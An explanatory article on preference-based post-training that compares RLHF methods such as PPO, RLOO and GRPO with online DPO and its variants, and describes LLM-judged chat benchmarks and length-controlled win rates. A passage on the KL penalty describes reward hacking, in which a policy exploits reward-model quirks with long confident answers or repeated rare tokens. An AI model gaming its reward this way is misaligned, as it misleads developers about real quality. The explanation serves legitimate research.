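# Online preference learning compared with RLHF: the methods, the benchmarks and what the comparisons can show

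## What RLHF and online preference learning have in common

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply it after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. In the standard form of RLHF, a reward model learns from the judgements to give any answer a numerical score, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

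Online preference learning is newer and simpler than RLHF. As in RLHF, the language model writes answers during training and these are compared, but each comparison is used to update the model directly, without a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The best-known method of this kind is online direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both approaches start from the same kind of model, use the same kind of data and, at least in theory, have the same mathematical objective.

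### One prompt through the pipeline

A pretrained model only continues text. In a typical example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 is given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with a jumble of web text. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose training recipe became the template, needed roughly 10,000 such examples.

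*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. A good demonstration apologises, gives a reason and names a new deadline. After fine-tuning on many demonstrations, the model can write passable answers to new prompts, but their quality varies from one sample to the next. So the developers sample two answers to the same prompt. One might be a courteous apology, while the other advises the student to just say they were busy. If a person reads both and prefers the apology, the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer form one record of preference data. Such records usually cost less than demonstrations, because judging an answer is easier than writing one.

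Whoever or whatever supplies these labels during training is the annotator. It may be a person, a reward model or another language model.

A label shows which answer won and nothing about the margin. To get from labels to scores, both families normally rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

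$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the apology scores 1.5 and the curt answer 0.7, the gap is 0.8, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.449), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.7 would also give 69%, because adding a constant to every score leaves the gap the same. A reward of 1.5 therefore means little by itself, and average rewards from two reward models are not comparable.

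The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator picked the apology and 1.17 if they picked the curt answer. Training reduces this loss by adjusting the scores to fit the annotators' choices better.

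The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are consistent, but a group's preferences may not be, even when each member's are. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people each rank three answers. By two votes to one, the group prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Both families of methods share this weakness, and it gives neither an advantage.

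### The shared objective

From here on the language model in training is the policy, the term for whatever chooses the actions in reinforcement learning. It is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, written $\pi$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. Standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

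$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the policy writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by the KL divergence. This is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. An answer that is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes about 3.0. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, this subtracts 0.3 units of reward, so the answer's reward must be at least that much higher to make up for it. In this direction, with answers sampled from the policy, the divergence most heavily penalizes answers that the policy writes often and the reference model almost never would.

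The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes the policy favor higher-reward answers more strongly. If the reference model gives equal probability to the two replies to the professor, whose rewards differ by 0.8, the best policy makes the apology 2.2 times as likely as the curt answer at a $\beta$ of 1, and 55 times as likely at 0.2. DPO derives its loss by rearranging this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, so online DPO can use the same objective without reinforcement learning.

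The objective penalises movement away from the reference model because the reward is only a proxy for quality. The reward model has learned from a finite set of comparisons, mostly between answers of the kind the reference model writes, and for such answers its scores follow the annotators' preferences fairly well. An optimiser with no other constraint will favour whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything an annotator compared, where the score is an extrapolation. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well but help no more than short ones, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model favours them. This is called reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while quality by the intended standard stalls or falls.

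Lambert also describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first model while tracking its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second.

The KL term keeps the policy near answers whose scores are somewhat trustworthy. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) also use it to preserve the reference model's existing knowledge. The term only partly prevents over-optimisation. Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model, and a larger $\beta$ reduces the risk but also limits improvement. Online preference learning has the same problem, since a policy can learn to exploit the flaws in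 an annotator's judgements just as it can exploit those in a reward model.

### PPO, and its replacements for the value model

The objective averages over every answer the policy might write, so nobody can compute it exactly, and reinforcement-learning algorithms work from sampled answers instead. They raise the probability of the tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) in answers that did better than expected, and lower it in answers that did worse. The advantage is how much better or worse than expected an answer did. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how much they let one batch of answers change the policy.

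Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic choice. In each round, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and a KL penalty is subtracted at each token. A second network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. It is usually another full-sized copy of the language model, and it is trained by comparing its predictions with the actual rewards. In the simplest version, if the value model predicted 0.5 at a token and the answer then received 1.3, that token's advantage is 0.8. Because the predictions can change from token to token, two tokens in the same answer can receive different credit.

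PPO then takes several clipped update steps on the same batch. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and it ignores gains from moving this ratio beyond a narrow band around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a token started at a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage, the update pushes its probability up until it reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the update pushes the probability down until it reaches 0.08. Clipping only blocks further movement in a direction the policy has already gone, so a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 0.07 still gets the full push up. According to Lambert, the algorithm commonly takes one to four steps before it discards the answers and the policy writes new ones.

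PPO limits how far the policy can move in two ways. The clip limits its distance from its own recent version, and the KL penalty limits its distance from the reference model. He et al. argue that these limits come into conflict as training proceeds, because a policy that has moved far from the reference model can then move only to policies close to both the reference model and its own recent version.

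The value model takes up memory and is awkward to train. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids it by sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing each answer's reward with the average of the others. Suppose four answers earn 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The first has an advantage of 0.8, because the other three average 0.2, and the last has an advantage of −0.8, because the other three average 0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is cruder than PPO's token-by-token estimates. RLOO also drops PPO's clip. Zeng and colleagues relay the argument for dropping it, which is that the clip guards against noisy updates and language-model fine-tuning isn't noisy enough to need it.

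Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeekMath, also compares answers within a group but keeps PPO's ratio and clip. It subtracts the average of the whole group from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so the first answer's advantage is about 1.34. Without the division it would be 0.6, which differs from RLOO's 0.8 only by a constant factor of 4/3. Lambert derives this equivalence in general. When all the answers to a prompt score nearly alike, the division turns small differences into large advantages. Some researchers leave it out, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) defines the advantage as the difference from the group average.

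### Three distinctions that papers often merge

Online preference learning keeps RLHF's sampling and annotator but drops the rest of the procedure. In its usual form, the policy writes two answers, the annotator picks one, and a direct preference loss such as DPO's raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This requires no advantage estimates or value model.

How online preference learning relates to RLHF is hard to see because papers use the terms inconsistently. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "online preference learning" for the original RLHF. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) introduces DPO as "offline" and PPO as "on-policy", as if those were opposites, but the two terms describe separate properties.

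A method is online if new feedback arrives during training, and offline if all the answers and labels date from before training. Training is on-policy when the current version of the policy wrote the answers, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, such as a human, a stronger model or an earlier version of the policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps these two distinctions separate. For example, training on a fixed dataset of answers that the starting model wrote is offline, but it is on-policy for the first update and becomes more off-policy with every step after that. PPO is online throughout but slightly off-policy within each batch, because by the third or fourth step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers.

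The methods also differ in whether they use an explicit reward model. Offline DPO does not use one. Online DPO uses one, as PPO does, if a reward model picks the winner of each pair, but it doesn't need one if a person or a prompted language model picks the winner.

| Method | Feedback | Who writes the training answers | Explicit reward model | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Offline | Whoever wrote the dataset | No | Direct preference loss |
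| Iterative DPO | Online, in rounds | The policy as it stood at the start of the round | Depends on the annotator | Direct preference loss |
| Online DPO | Online, every batch | The current policy | Depends on the annotator | Direct preference loss |
| PPO | Online, every batch | The current policy, with a few steps of reuse | Yes, plus a value model | Clipped, with an advantage per token |
| GRPO | Online, every batch | The current policy, several answers per prompt | Yes, or an automatic checker for tasks such as mathematics | Clipped, with an advantage per answer |

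In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) class every row except the first as online. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a hybrid that generates fresh answers, as PPO does, and uses the offline DPO loss function. According to the same guide, generation takes 60% of the compute in PPO and GRPO. Online DPO also has to generate answers, so most of the compute and effort it saves over PPO comes from not having to run or tune a value model.

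The table also shows how many differences a comparison can confound. Offline DPO and PPO differ in nearly every column. Online DPO and PPO differ in little except the update if they use the same reward model. But if a language model labels the pairs for online DPO while PPO uses a reward model trained on older human data, the source of the feedback differs too, and a gap in the results could come from either the update or the feedback.

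### Baselines, judges and win rates

A baseline is an existing method that researchers run alongside a new one to see whether the new one adds anything. (Reinforcement-learning papers also use the word, in an unrelated sense, for the average that RLOO and GRPO subtract.) The usual measure for such comparisons is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge is the human or language model that compares answers during evaluation, the same task that the annotator does to provide preferences for training. If one language model fills both roles, the model that supplied the policy's training preferences also evaluates the result.

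A win rate depends on the opponent and on how ties are counted. He et al. tested PPO and a variant of their own on 1,000 prompts, with the language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct as judge. PPO beat the starting model 81% of the time and the variant did so 90% of the time, but the variant beat PPO only 60% of the time. Zeng et al. reproduce a result in which GPT-4, judging PPO against offline DPO, gave PPO 42% wins, 28% ties and 30% losses. PPO's win rate there is 42% if ties count as non-wins, 58% if they are excluded, and 56% if each counts as half a win.

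He and colleagues' full method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), shows why a new algorithm needs baselines from both families. DAR samples answers from the current policy and scores them, as PPO does, but replaces the reinforcement-learning update with a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. If DAR had been compared only with PPO and won, the gain might have come simply from avoiding PPO's fragile training procedure, which online DPO also avoids. A win over online DPO alone might have come from using the size of each reward, as PPO does, instead of a preference label that records only the winner. A comparison with offline DPO alone would have been weaker still, because it would have credited DAR with the benefit of fresh answers, which all online methods share. He and colleagues tested DAR against both kinds of baseline and report that it outperforms both.

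## How the online preference methods work

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the loss used in both offline and online DPO from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective.

### From the exact solution to the DPO loss

Written as an equation, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

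where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up a term for every possible answer to the prompt, so the formula is no use for building the best policy directly. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and solved for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The troublesome term now depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, define the separation $h$ as

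$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}$$

It measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer, compared with the reference model. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

This loss is the reward model's training loss with $\beta h$ in place of the difference between the two answers' scores. The policy also serves as a reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

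In the example of the two replies to the professor, with $\beta$ at 0.1, $h$ is zero before training, so the implied chance that the apology wins is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the apology three times as likely as it was and the curt reply half as likely, $h$ rises to $\log 6$, or about 1.8. This raises the implied chance only to 54% and lowers the loss to 0.61. Reaching the 69% that corresponds to a reward gap of 0.8 requires an $h$ of 8, a 3,000-fold change in the odds. The change per token is small, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both replies are 100 tokens long, it is enough for each token of the apology to become about 4% more likely and each token of the curt reply about 4% less likely.

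The update that reduces the loss is

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^-|x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front is the pair's weight, which starts at $\beta/2$, rises towards $\beta$ if the policy ranks the pair incorrectly, and shrinks as the correct ranking becomes stronger. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, training can also lower the probability of both, provided the rejected one falls further.

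Rafailov and colleagues prove that the rewriting loses no generality. For any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and this difference changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, add that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even if real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as some set of finite rewards fits the data best, which is often not the case.

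### What happens to a pair that is already well separated

If annotators always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite reward gap. The DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so its optimum gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that unanimous labels are common in small samples. If 80% of people would prefer an answer, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. They argue that standard RLHF is less affected because, in practice, the reward model underfits such data and its scores stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

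Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge, a loss that is zero beyond a threshold:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max(0,\; 1 - \beta h)$$

The original SLiC algorithm also includes a supervised term, which comparisons of the three losses usually leave out. The numbers below show each loss's effect on the separation at a $\beta$ of 0.1, where a positive number means the loss widens the separation and a negative number means it narrows it.

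| Separation $h$ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0.018 | −20 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.005 | −50 | 0 |

Only the signs and trends can be compared across columns, not the sizes, because the learning rate can absorb a constant factor. DPO keeps widening the gap, but more and more slowly. SLiC stops widening it at 10, and IPO narrows a larger gap back to 5. If there are two answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the same answer is always preferred, IPO with a $\beta$ of 1 settles on a probability of 62% for that answer, while DPO pushes it towards 100%.

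The drawback of IPO's restraint is that it sets the same target gap for every pair. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this makes the signal stronger on close calls, where the true gap is smaller than the target, and much weaker on clear wins.

The meaning of $\beta$ also differs between losses and between papers. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write IPO with a target of $1/\beta$, twice the value above. They compared the losses offline on a summarisation task and found similar peak performance once each loss had a suitable $\beta$. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used 0.1 for DPO, 1.0 for IPO and 0.002 for SLiC. With those settings, IPO's target separation is 0.5, while SLiC's hinge would switch off only at 500, which a short summary is unlikely to reach, so SLiC in effect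 applies a constant push throughout training.

### The online loop

An offline dataset can be out of line with the policy in two ways, which Guo and colleagues separate. Some other model may have written the answers, so they differ from the policy's own even before training starts. And the policy moves during training while the dataset does not. Their loop removes both mismatches, and it works with any of the three losses:

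1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample two answers to it from the current policy.
3. Have the annotator choose the better one.
4. Compute the loss on that pair and take one gradient step.
5. Go back to the first step with the updated policy.

The reference model in the loss stays frozen throughout. Guo and colleagues ran the loop on batches of 128 prompts, with a larger language model as the annotator. It compared each pair of answers in both orders to average out any bias towards the first or second position. Human annotators could be used equally well in principle, but waiting for them at every step would be slow and expensive. A reward model is quicker, but if it was trained on older answers, the mismatch with the policy's current answers is in the reward model's training data instead of the policy's. In self-rewarding methods, the policy labels its own answers.

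The policy's parameters affect the loss in the fourth step directly, but also indirectly, by influencing which answers are sampled and therefore which one the annotator prefers. Guo and colleagues choose to ignore the indirect effects and treat the labelled pair as fixed data, so no gradient passes through sampling or labelling. The full gradient would contain an extra term that makes pairs with a high loss less likely to appear. That term would teach the policy to write pairs it already ranks correctly, whether or not the answers are good.

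Online DPO falls between offline DPO and RLHF. In offline DPO, the model's parameters affect the loss on each pair but not which pairs it trains on. In RLHF, the parameters affect the average reward only by changing which responses the model samples, so RLHF needs policy-gradient methods to estimate how a change in the parameters would change that average. In online DPO, the parameters affect both the loss on each pair and which pairs are sampled, but the update accounts only for the first effect. Because every step changes the distribution of the next pairs, training is not quite gradient descent on any fixed function.

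Sampling from the policy also changes how the loss restrains it. Tang and colleagues show that, when the policy is close to the reference model, a smooth loss such as DPO's pushes it towards preferred answers and penalises the square of $h$. The penalty applies only to answers in the training pairs. If those answers come from the current policy, the penalty's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. If they come from a fixed dataset, the two gradients can point in different directions, and the policy can drift on answers that the dataset lacks. The claim that DPO optimises the RLHF objective is therefore closer to literally true online than offline.

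Even with fresh answers, however, DPO can keep widening the gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers. If a reward model always picks the higher-scoring answer, the same answer wins every time the pair is labelled, even when the scores are nearly equal. The loss then keeps falling as the policy's implied preference for that answer approaches certainty, so how far the gap widens depends largely on the length of training and the learning rate.

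### Variants

Most later methods change one part of this loop. Iterative DPO changes how often the policy generates new answers. In each round, the policy answers thousands of prompts at once, an annotator (usually a reward model) labels all the pairs, and training uses the whole batch before the next round. Generation and training can then run as separate jobs, which is easier to engineer. By the end of a round, though, training is off-policy because the answers came from an earlier version of the policy.

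Other variants update the reference model during training. BPO keeps the policy close to the "behaviour" policy (the B in its name), which is the reinforcement-learning term for the policy that collected the data, instead of the original fine-tuned model. This allows the policy to drift further from the original model overall. If each round reaches the exact optimum for the same reward and the next round uses the result as its reference, every round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. Five rounds at a $\beta$ of 0.5 therefore give the same result as a single round at 0.1. When a comparison uses the same $\beta$ for a fixed-reference and a moving-reference method, the moving-reference method can still drift further.

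A larger family of methods drops the assumption that every answer has a score. When a group's preferences run in a circle, as in the example of three voters and three answers, no answer is best, but there is still a best policy. If each answer beats the next by two votes to one, a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any other policy. Rafailov and colleagues note that the literature on learning from comparisons calls such a policy a von Neumann winner. To find one, these methods treat alignment as a game between two policies and look for a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

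Offline IPO maximises the policy's win rate against the model that wrote the dataset, minus the KL penalty. In online IPO the policy writes the answers, so it competes against itself, and training can settle only where the policy is its own best response. Winata and colleagues accordingly report that online IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm designed for this game (MD stands for mirror descent, its optimisation method). In Nash-MD the policy competes with a blend of itself and the reference model, which makes training more stable. IPO-MD samples its pairs of answers from this blend and applies the IPO loss to them.

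Three more members of the family work in rounds:

- Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) estimates how often each answer beats other answers from the current policy, then fits the change in the answer's log-probability to that win rate.
- Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) avoids estimating win rates. It uses a squared loss on pairs, with a pull towards both the reference model and the previous round's policy.
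- Optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO) adds a prediction step: it treats the last round's preferences as a forecast of the next round's, which in theory speeds up convergence.

Exploration methods address a different weakness, which is that the loop can learn only about answers the policy generates. If a good kind of answer has a probability of one in 10,000, it will appear in about two of every 10,000 pairs, and the policy may converge on something worse long before one appears. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of answers sampled from the reference model, leaving more for unfamiliar ones. Self-exploring language models (SELM) also add an optimistic term, which favours answers whose reward could be high. Count-based exploration gives a bonus that shrinks as similar answers accumulate.

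Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, applied an algebraic test to 33 of these methods and concluded that SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO and XPO all reduce to the same form as DPO. But the test is loose. It treats two objectives as equivalent if they rank answers the same way and lead to the same ideal decisions, and it looks at the loss on a given pair. This makes it poorly suited to detecting how Nash-MD and XPO differ from DPO, which is largely in where the answers come from or in what they add to encourage new ones. The paper is more persuasive as a warning that a new derivation does not necessarily produce a new update.

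### RLOO as a preference loss

The loop is like RLHF except in its fourth step, and even that difference can disappear. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a loss that compares the policy's implicit rewards with the reward model's explicit rewards. With a particular choice of loss, the update is the same as RLOO's.

The policy writes $K$ answers to a prompt. Let $a_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_k|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|x)}$ be the implicit reward of answer $k$, and $r_k$ its score from the reward model. Write $\bar a_{-k}$ and $\bar r_{-k}$ for the averages of these quantities over the other $K-1$ answers, and subtract them to centre both:

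$$\hat a_k = a_k - \bar a_{-k}, \qquad \hat r_k = r_k - \bar r_{-k}$$

Centring removes the unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$, just as taking a difference did for DPO. The loss is the squared mismatch, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (\hat a_k - \hat r_k)^2$. Each $a_k$ appears in its own term and in the averages of all the others, and the contributions combine into

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L} = \frac{\beta K}{K-1} \sum_k (\hat r_k - \hat a_k)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_k|x)$$

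RLOO subtracts the KL penalty from each score, which gives $r_k - a_k$, and then subtracts the average of the same quantity over the other answers. The resulting advantage is $\hat r_k - \hat a_k$, and RLOO multiplies it by the same gradient, $\nabla \log \pi(y_k|x)$, so the two updates are equal up to a constant factor. This equality requires fresh samples and no gradient through sampling, and the online loop already meets both conditions.

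With two answers the loss simplifies to $(\beta h - (r_1 - r_2))^2$, where $h$ is the separation of the first answer from the second and $r_1 - r_2$ is the gap between their rewards. IPO's loss has the same form but uses a fixed target in place of the actual reward gap. In the same framework, DPO corresponds to a logistic measure of mismatch instead of squared error and an infinite target, which treats every preferred answer as infinitely better than the rejected one.

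Sun and colleagues' derivation stands, although Gaikwad's classification seems to contradict it by listing RLOO among the methods that no pairwise loss can reproduce. Gaikwad's reason is that an answer's advantage depends on its group, but the difference between two answers' advantages doesn't depend on the other answers' scores. For example, if two answers in a group of four score 1.0 and 0.6, their RLOO advantages differ by 0.53 whatever the other two score, leaving the KL penalty aside, because changing the other scores shifts both advantages equally.

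Gaikwad's objection does hold for GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, so the difference between two answers' advantages depends on the other answers in the group. In a group by themselves, the same two answers get advantages of +1 and −1, a difference of 2. If the group also includes answers that score 0.2 and −0.2, the two get 1.34 and 0.45, a difference of 0.89.

### The first update, worked through

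The methods differ most visibly in how much weight they give each pair of answers. Suppose training has just begun, so the policy equals the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy writes two answers, and every method uses the same reward model to score them. In one case the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, and in the other 0.52 and 0.50. Each update is a weight times $\nabla \log \pi(y^+|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^-|x)$.

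| Method | Scores 1.2 and 0.4 | Scores 0.52 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, two answers | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Online DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GRPO, two answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For RLOO, the KL penalty is still zero, the advantages are 0.8 and −0.8, and averaging over two answers gives 0.40. The near-tie gives 0.01 by the same steps. Online DPO receives only the name of the winner, and its weight is $\beta\,\sigma(0)$, or 0.05, in both cases. GRPO divides each answer's distance from the mean by a standard deviation of the same size, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, and the average leaves 0.5. (This ignores GRPO's clipping and its averaging over answer length.)

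The weights are best compared along each row, since a different learning rate would change the numbers down a column. RLOO gives the clear win 40 times the weight of the near-tie, while the other two methods weight them equally. If the reward model's small differences are mostly noise, online DPO and two-sample GRPO put half their weight on noise. However, an occasional wild score from the reward model does not inflate their weights. A faulty score of 20 against 0 would give RLOO a weight of 10 but leave the other two unchanged. Similarly, multiplying all scores by ten makes RLOO's weights ten times as large and does not affect the others.

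Online DPO can recover the size of the gap between two scores if the annotator picks the better answer with the Bradley–Terry probability, as a varied group of people might. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, this annotator picks the better answer 69% of the time, and the wins and losses average out to a weight of 0.019. For the near-tie, the figures are 50.5% and 0.0005. The ratio between the two weights is 38 to 1, almost the same as RLOO's. So part of what online DPO loses depends on the annotator, and it loses the most with a reward model that always picks the higher-scoring answer.

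The weights also change differently as the separation grows. When the separation of the first pair reaches 8, the implicit reward gap equals the real gap of 0.8, so RLOO's weight is zero. Online DPO with a consistent annotator still has a weight of 0.031, so it keeps increasing the separation.

### Two-sample GRPO and DPO

Several papers explicitly connect GRPO to DPO, mostly for tasks such as mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, rewrite GRPO as a contrast between the right and wrong answers in a group. With one right answer and one wrong one, GRPO raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong one with a weight of one half, which they describe as an online form of DPO. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) arrives at a similar contrast. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026)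 gives the weight for any group as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ of the $G$ answers are right. The weight is 0.5 for one right answer out of two and 0.24 for one out of 16.

Wu and colleagues also found that, on reasoning tasks, GRPO with two answers per prompt kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16, using an eighth of the generated answers and 21% of the training time. This is partly because the luck of each pairing averages out over many pairs. If the policy is right 90% of the time, a right answer is paired with a wrong one only one time in ten, so its average advantage is 0.1, which is how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. However, at that success rate 82% of pairs provide no training signal because both answers are right or both are wrong, compared with 19% of groups of 16. A reward model with graded scores seldom produces exact ties, so it avoids this problem, but pairs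 with nearly equal scores then get full weight.

The subtitle of *It Takes Two*, which calls GRPO "secretly DPO", is somewhat too strong. The analysis leaves out the KL term, and the weight of one half stays the same however far apart the two answers already are, whereas DPO's weight falls as the separation grows. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) state the relation more exactly in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, proving that for right-or-wrong rewards and without clipping, GRPO and DPO push each pair in the same direction and differ only in a positive weight. The two methods can still produce different policies, because the weights determine which pairs have more effect when their updates conflict.

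Truong and colleagues extend this to agents, models that call tools over many steps. Their method samples several attempts from the current policy and scores each for correctness, with small deductions for length and tool calls. The best and worst attempts form a preference pair. The scoring comes from RLHF and the loss from the DPO family, so neither label describes the method much better than the other.

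PPO differs more from online DPO than RLOO does, because it assigns credit token by token and takes repeated clipped steps on each batch, which a loss on whole answers cannot reproduce. Comparing online DPO with two-sample RLOO, using the same reward model for both, comes close to isolating the effect of the pair weights. A comparison with PPO would also include the effects of its other differences.

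## Public chat benchmarks and LLM judges

Researchers usually test a new preference method on public chat benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. They often report results on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench together. All three use a language model as the judge, so they measure how highly that model rates the answers. Many researchers also run tests with definite right answers to check whether training has damaged the model's other abilities.

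### What each test scores

| Test | Prompts | Who or what scores the answers | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo's answer |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 difficult user prompts | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314's answer |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 coding and maths prompts, plus creative writing | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | o3-mini's answer (Gemini 2.0 Flash's for creative writing) |
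| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | GPT-4 | Nothing; each reply gets a grade from 1 to 10 |
| IFEval | 541 prompts with checkable instructions | A program | The instructions |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | An answer key | The correct option |
| GSM8K | School-level maths word problems | An answer key | The correct number |

On AlpacaEval, the judge sees the tested model's answer and the baseline's in random order and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average probability is the win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that length could easily change this score. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate rose from 50% to 64% when they asked it for as much detail as possible, and fell to 23% when they asked it to be concise.

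Their remedy is to estimate what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(m + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + d_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model's overall advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect for this model. $d_x$ adjusts for prompts that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging the predictions over all prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

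Suppose $m$ is −0.4, $\phi$ is 0.9 and $d_x$ is zero. If an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.69, which raises the predicted chance of winning from 40% to 57%.

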